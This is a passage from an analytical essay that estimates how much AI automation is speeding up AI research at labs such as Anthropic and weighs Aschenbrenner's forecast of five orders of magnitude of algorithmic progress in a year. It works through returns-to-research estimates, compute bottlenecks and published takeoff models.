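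Given the same measured acceleration, AI could therefore more than offset a year without new chips or fall just short of doing so. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours regulations that limit R&D compute. METR could probably narrow the range by publishing how Anthropic's experiment compute changed after October 2025, but only if Anthropic agreed.

### Google DeepMind's account of its progress

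Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also described a major factor behind his lab's growing capabilities as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. He said this in an interview published on November 29, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which also links recursive self-improvement to the lab's faster launch schedule.

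This is hard to compare with METR's estimate. AI could be a major factor in progress while the pace stays the same, if its help only offsets ideas getting harder to find. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster, by dividing the same year of progress into more releases.

If a lab automated much of its coding but did not speed up overall, as the objection about experiment compute would lead us to expect, a shortage of chips would be only one possible explanation. The bottleneck could also be people's time, if they still had to check most of the code, or the coding agents might give researchers only a small labour uplift.

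AI may also have sped up some companies much more than others. This could explain METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which uses models from every developer. The difference could also arise if Anthropic's own index exaggerated the company's acceleration.

### Progress against Aschenbrenner's timetable

Aschenbrenner tentatively expected automation to speed up algorithmic progress 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, at least 3 times in 2027–28 and at least 10 times in 2028–29. METR's figure of 1.9 is not directly comparable, because it covers all of Anthropic's progress, including gains from larger training runs, and AI caused only some of the acceleration. The table converts several readings of the evidence into the speedup he forecast, that of algorithmic progress from automation. The low end of each range is correct if algorithms supplied two thirds of progress before the acceleration, and the high end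 if they supplied half.

| Acceleration of all progress | Share credited to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 80% | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 1.9 | 44% (Tadepalli) | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 80% | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| 1.1 (METR's lowest estimate) | 80% | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Anthropic is on or slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's schedule in the first three rows and behind it in the last. He also described automation at this stage quite well. He expected AI to do most of the engineering and to have blind spots elsewhere, and METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training.

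His next step, a threefold speed-up, depends on AI doing over 90% of a researcher's job. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Those dates would be earlier than Aschenbrenner's. The extrapolation extends a short trend in the amount of work AI does, and the last parts of the job may be harder to automate than the first.

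A lab that reaches twice its old pace on schedule may still not reach ten times the old pace. Formulas that give completely different results in the long run give similar ones at Anthropic's present level of automation. The table compares three of these formulas at uplifts from 12, the figure Anthropic's staff report, to 1,000, which 100 million automated researchers would provide under the square-root rule.

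| Formula | Algorithmic progress with a 12-fold uplift | With a 1,000-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour | 3.9 times as fast | 45 times |
| Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of one third, which matches Aschenbrenner's forecast | 2.3 times | 10 times |
| CES with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, roughly the manufacturing figure | 2.6 times | 4.9 times |

METR's main estimate is that AI has made Anthropic's algorithmic progress 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. The second and third formulas give results close to this, and Greenblatt's could too if ideas have become harder to find or if 12 is too high. Aschenbrenner's curve leads to his tenfold speed-up, while the manufacturing curve never exceeds sixfold, but at this point the two differ by only about a tenth, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

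## Whether a tenfold pace could last a year

To gain Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs in a year, a lab would have to sustain the tenfold pace for all twelve months, even as it used up the ideas that were easiest to find. In an ordinary decade, labs add people and chips every year, which helps offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to offset a decade's increase in difficulty through its own discoveries, which could give it more or better AI researchers and perhaps let it run more experiments.

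### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to compare how fast the AI workforce grows with how fast new ideas get harder to find. A lab has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the lab's software, so after two months the lab can run two researchers on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

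If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first doubling again takes two months, but the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. If this pattern continued without limit, the lab would reach infinite efficiency after eight months. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

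The returns to research, r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1, stays at the same rate when r is 1, and slows down when r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

A lab can still make several years of progress in one year if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give the example of a lab with an r of 0.7 that takes a month to double its software efficiency for the first time. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so its software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year. The lab starts at about seven times Aschenbrenner's trend and slows down throughout, but it still gains 1.5 OOMs, which would take three years at the trend.

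The workforce could grow fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI does all of the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the number of AI researchers by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. It is harder to work out how much extra progress such a workforce would make.

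### Estimates from papers and from payrolls

The most cited estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares the growth of research with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so it only just excludes a slowdown. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1.

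Ho and Whitfill measured research by the number of published papers. This measure gives productive researchers more weight than unproductive ones, but it misses ideas that come from other fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip over parts of a network, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research. Counting only language papers would leave out that research, but counting all vision papers would include many that never helped a language model.

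The data on efficiency are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Computer chess has much better data, because programs' playing strength gives a separate measurement for every year. Eth and Davidson's central estimate of r for chess is 0.8. Chess programs have little in common with language models, but it is a little worrying that r falls below 1 in the field with the best records.

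Neither papers nor playing strength measures chip use, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget. On that weighting, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year and training efficiency about threefold, which implies an r of about 0.96. With the weights Greenblatt uses, 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour, r would be just over 1.

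The second measure is probably too low, because OpenAI also used ideas from universities and other companies. Research outside the big labs has grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth in research and raise r. Still, counting people and chips instead of papers moves the best estimate from well above the threshold to almost exactly on it.

These figures all describe years when labs kept buying chips. For a lab with fixed chips, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labour's share of the research input, because better software would then increase only labour. With a share of one third, r falls from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows. Even the upper ends of their 90% intervals fall to between 0.7 and 1.1.

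This correction assumes that better algorithms do not increase the number of useful experiments a lab can run. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the compute needed for training, both inputs would grow and the original estimates would apply. Eth and Davidson take a position in between. They put r at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for fine-tuning, better tools and new abilities, and lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab with constant hardware.

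They also argue that ideas might run out faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever labs have bought larger clusters, researchers have been able to look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, and the first of these may have been easy to find. A lab that stopped buying chips would have no new scale to explore. No leading lab has done this, so historical estimates of r can't show how steeply returns would diminish if one did.

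Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the measured progress. Ho and Whitfill say such a finding could lower their confidence in a software intelligence explosion, although AI might also improve data by filtering it or writing new practice problems. Their analysis doesn't measure data separately, so any gains from better data show up as returns on research.

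### Aschenbrenner's rough calculation

Situational Awareness contains its own estimate of r, though Aschenbrenner doesn't use the symbol. At 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years. He thinks the number of people doing relevant work at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold over such a period, from tens to hundreds, and certainly less than 100-fold. If the number of researchers grew tenfold while algorithms improved 100-fold, r is about 2. Aschenbrenner reasons that in an automated lab, another 100-fold improvement would supply 100 times the research effort when only ten times as much was needed to keep up the pace, so progress would accelerate.

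His estimate is flawed because it counts only the people. Epoch AI has estimated that compute for AI experiments grew three- to fourfold a year, and at fourfold it would have grown 256-fold in the same four years. With Greenblatt's exponents, ten times the labour and 256 times the compute make the combined research input 43 times as large, and r falls from 2 to about 1.2. If the lab's chips are then fixed and better software adds only labour, r must be multiplied by 0.55, which gives about 0.67. Because this is below 1, the same four years of history point to a slowdown.

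Aschenbrenner also responds to the objection that ideas get harder to find by calling it a "knife-edge" assumption that the new workforce would be just large enough to keep progress at its old pace. He estimates that a lab might need thousands of researchers to sustain progress after another four years, and that it would have 100 million. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks automation would make no difference at the start.

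His other reply is that progress could be large even if it isn't self-sustaining. He compares automating research to a country raising its science spending from 1% to 20% of national income. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, but only after decades of much faster progress. A millionfold jump in research effort could likewise produce many OOMs of progress before the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas offset the extra effort.

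Aschenbrenner forecasts that limited compute would make a millionfold increase in research effort worth only a tenfold increase in pace, so he can't count the full millionfold when he argues that it would offset ideas getting harder to find. By his rough calculation, a tenfold increase in research effort goes with a 100-fold improvement in algorithms. A one-time tenfold boost would carry the lab through two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress before its pace fell back to the old trend, while a full millionfold boost would carry it through twelve. The shortage of chips therefore limits both the lab's speed at the start of the year and how long that speed can last, unless the lab's discoveries relieve the shortage.

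### An illustrative year

A simple formula shows how much depends on those discoveries. This is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Let A be the efficiency of the lab's algorithms, with A = 1 at the start of the year:

proportional growth of A per year = 1.15 × 10 × A^(φ − β)

The 1.15 is Aschenbrenner's trend of 0.5 OOMs a year written as a continuous growth rate, and the 10 is his speed-up. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 2/3, which corresponds to an r of 1.5, each tenfold improvement makes further progress 4.6 times as hard. φ measures how strongly better algorithms increase the research input, which combines labour and experiments. If φ equals β, the two effects cancel and the lab gains the full 5 OOMs in a year.

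Two of the values for φ come from Greenblatt's exponents. If better algorithms multiply the lab's research labour but not its useful experiments, φ is 0.55, the exponent on labour. If they multiply both, φ is 1, the sum of the exponents on labour and compute.

| What better algorithms give the lab | φ | Progress in the year | Pace at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra research input | 0 | 1.4 OOMs | 1.2 times the old trend |
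| More research labour, no more useful experiments | 0.55 | 3.2 OOMs | 4.3 times |
| More of both | 1 | 5 OOMs after three months | still accelerating |

With no extra input, the lab would make almost three years of progress and then slow nearly to its old pace. It would take about 280 years to reach 5 OOMs, because its research input would stay the same while ideas kept getting harder to find. With more labour but no more useful experiments, it would reach 5 OOMs in a little over two years. This is slower than Aschenbrenner's forecast but still about five times as fast as the old trend.

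If experiments multiply too, the first OOM takes 51 days, the second 24, the third 11, the fourth five and the fifth just over two. The formula reaches infinity on about the 95th day. Something would have to stop the growth before then, but the lab could pass five OOMs first.

The middle row is probably too generous to Aschenbrenner, whose forecast fits an exponent of one sixth on labour rather than 0.55. With that value for φ, the lab makes 1.7 OOMs of progress in the year. If the tenfold pace is close to a ceiling set by fixed compute, extra labour adds almost nothing and the result is closer to 1.4. The last row doesn't depend on how the exponents are split between labour and experiments, as long as they add up to 1.

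The results also depend on β, which is very uncertain. The next table covers the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, plus two less favourable values.

| β | r | No extra research input | More labour only | More labour and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.6 OOMs | 5.8 OOMs | 5 OOMs after 2.2 months |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 5 OOMs after 3.1 months |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5 OOMs after 5.3 months |
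| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 5 OOMs after 12 months |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 OOMs |

More labour alone is enough to produce the 5 OOMs Aschenbrenner forecasts only at the most favourable value of β. If the number of experiments grows as well, his forecast holds in every row except the last. For most of the range, his forecast therefore depends on whether a lab can use more efficient algorithms to run a greater number of useful experiments.

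Larger experiments may absorb part of each efficiency gain, though nobody has measured how much. With β = 2/3 and Greenblatt's exponents, the tenfold pace lasts the whole year if larger experiments absorb no more than about three quarters of each gain, measured in orders of magnitude. With an exponent of one sixth on labour, the limit falls to 40%, because experiments then matter more.

A faster trend before automation would raise the year's gain less than proportionally, because faster progress also brings the harder ideas sooner. In its simple model of AI timelines, METR assumes that software was improving fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, in January 2026. If the lab starts at ten times that pace, it gains 1.6 OOMs instead of 1.4 with no extra input, and 3.9 instead of 3.2 with more labour only.

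The formula optimistically assumes that the lab runs at ten times the old pace from the first day, and that every discovery immediately improves its AI researchers, with no wait for a new model to finish training. It also treats research labour as proportional to A, although better training methods produce smarter researchers rather than more of them. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little, so intelligence may matter far more than the number of researchers. They also note that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute.

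### Limits on runaway growth

When φ is greater than β, the formula predicts infinite progress in a finite time. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this kind of prediction depends partly on economists' habit of raising A to a fixed power. If growth in A were instead proportional to A times its logarithm, progress would accelerate forever without ever becoming infinite. Ord thinks this could happen if, for instance, each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, but he considers such cases a narrow range of possibilities.

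His more practical point is about generation time, the time a better AI takes to produce the next improvement. In the model, progress can become infinite only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The fifth OOM in the illustration takes about two days, so a lab that needed a week to test and deploy an improvement could not keep up.

This rules out the end of the curve but not Aschenbrenner's forecast, which needs only 5 OOMs in a year. With a generation time of ten days, a lab could complete 36 rounds in that year, and each would have to improve efficiency by 38%. With a generation time of a month, each round would have to improve it 2.6-fold. If every round depended on a long training run and took 90 days, the lab would complete only four, and each would have to improve efficiency 18-fold.

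The usual models also let a lab divide its research among any number of workers. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of the best researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a different formula, in which the current quality of the software limits how much a sudden influx of research can achieve. His formula seems more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill say it is harder to estimate from data.

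Ord adds that most of these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He treats them as something of a lower bound, since a lab could also make its AI smarter whenever that helped more than running additional copies. This bound may not hold for a lab with fixed chips, because the version he discusses uses compute only to run AI researchers and has no separate input for experiments.

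Progress must also stop when software gets as efficient as it can be, and nobody knows how far away that point is. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then asked others to review the guesses. One author later agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range used in the article's simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The limit would stop a tenfold pace from lasting a year only if it is less than 5 OOMs away.

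### Published forecasts

Davidson has estimated the probability of almost exactly what Aschenbrenner predicts. In his Forethought article on compute bottlenecks, he gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as an increase of at least 5 OOMs in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative.

He wrote the article to explain why he doesn't find the compute objection convincing, but he still thinks 5 OOMs in a year is less likely than not. He expects that a shortage of compute probably won't stop an explosion early on but could well stop it after a few OOMs. In the illustration, that would mean φ starts above β and falls below it during the year. He also says that his earlier report with Eth, which assumed no hard limit from compute, was probably a bit too optimistic about how easily labour can replace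 compute.

Chan and colleagues give a more dramatic estimate. If r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and no other bottleneck appeared, they estimate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, as well as Eth and Davidson.

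Their calculation starts with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. For its two exponents, it uses the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which are 1.01 for how fast new ideas get harder to find and 1.40 for how strongly progress responds to research labour. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after 17 months the pace has risen tenfold. On these figures, the lab would gain only about 1.1 OOMs in the first year but reach 5 OOMs after about 19 months.

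The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and assumes no immediate boost when millions of AI researchers arrive, although Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million. Aschenbrenner's scenario starts at ten times today's pace and has to sustain it, while Chan and colleagues' calculation takes 17 months to reach that speed.

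It is optimistic in other respects. With an exponent of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers increases the pace 2.6-fold, although duplicated work should keep the increase below twofold. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and trust the ratio of the two exponents more than either one alone. If the exponent on labour were 0.5, the AI Futures Project's guess for extra coders, and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about 44 months instead of 17.

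Chan and colleagues also leave compute and data out of their calculation for simplicity. If chips were fixed and experiments did not come to need less compute, Greenblatt's exponents would reduce the 1.40 to 0.77, which is below 1.01, so progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They write that the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to. They add that estimates of r from a period of rapid growth in compute are probably too high for a lab whose compute has stopped growing.

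Other forecasters include experiments in their models. AI Futures Project describes two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, in which research input depends on experiment compute, the compute that runs AI workers, and the share of tasks AI can do. In AI Futures Project's own model, research effort is the number of experiments a lab can complete multiplied by its research taste. Better AI has better taste, so each experiment yields more progress and the pace can rise even if the number of experiments doesn't.

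With Lifland's choice of parameters, that model gives a 38% chance that improving taste alone would make progress accelerate until it approached physical limits. Jaffe and Sherburn's later simulations gave a higher chance. For this to happen, taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder. This condition has the same form as the one in the illustration, with the growth of taste in place of φ. Improving taste is therefore the most plausible way to keep up a tenfold pace if the number of useful experiments is fixed, but it requires taste to keep improving well beyond the human level.

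Many of Lifland's simulations go quickly from fully automated coding to superintelligence without such a runaway, and the median simulation takes five years. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expect a faster transition than their model predicts, because of considerations it leaves out.

These forecasts differ mostly because forecasters make different assumptions about experiments, and Ho and Whitfill argue that more modelling of the same data won't settle the matter. They propose assigning researchers compute budgets at random and comparing how many improvements each group finds, which would show how much progress a lab loses when its researchers have fewer chips. They would also test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still help in large ones, to see whether smaller experiments can make up for that loss. Only a few organisations could run this second test at the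 scale of the largest models.
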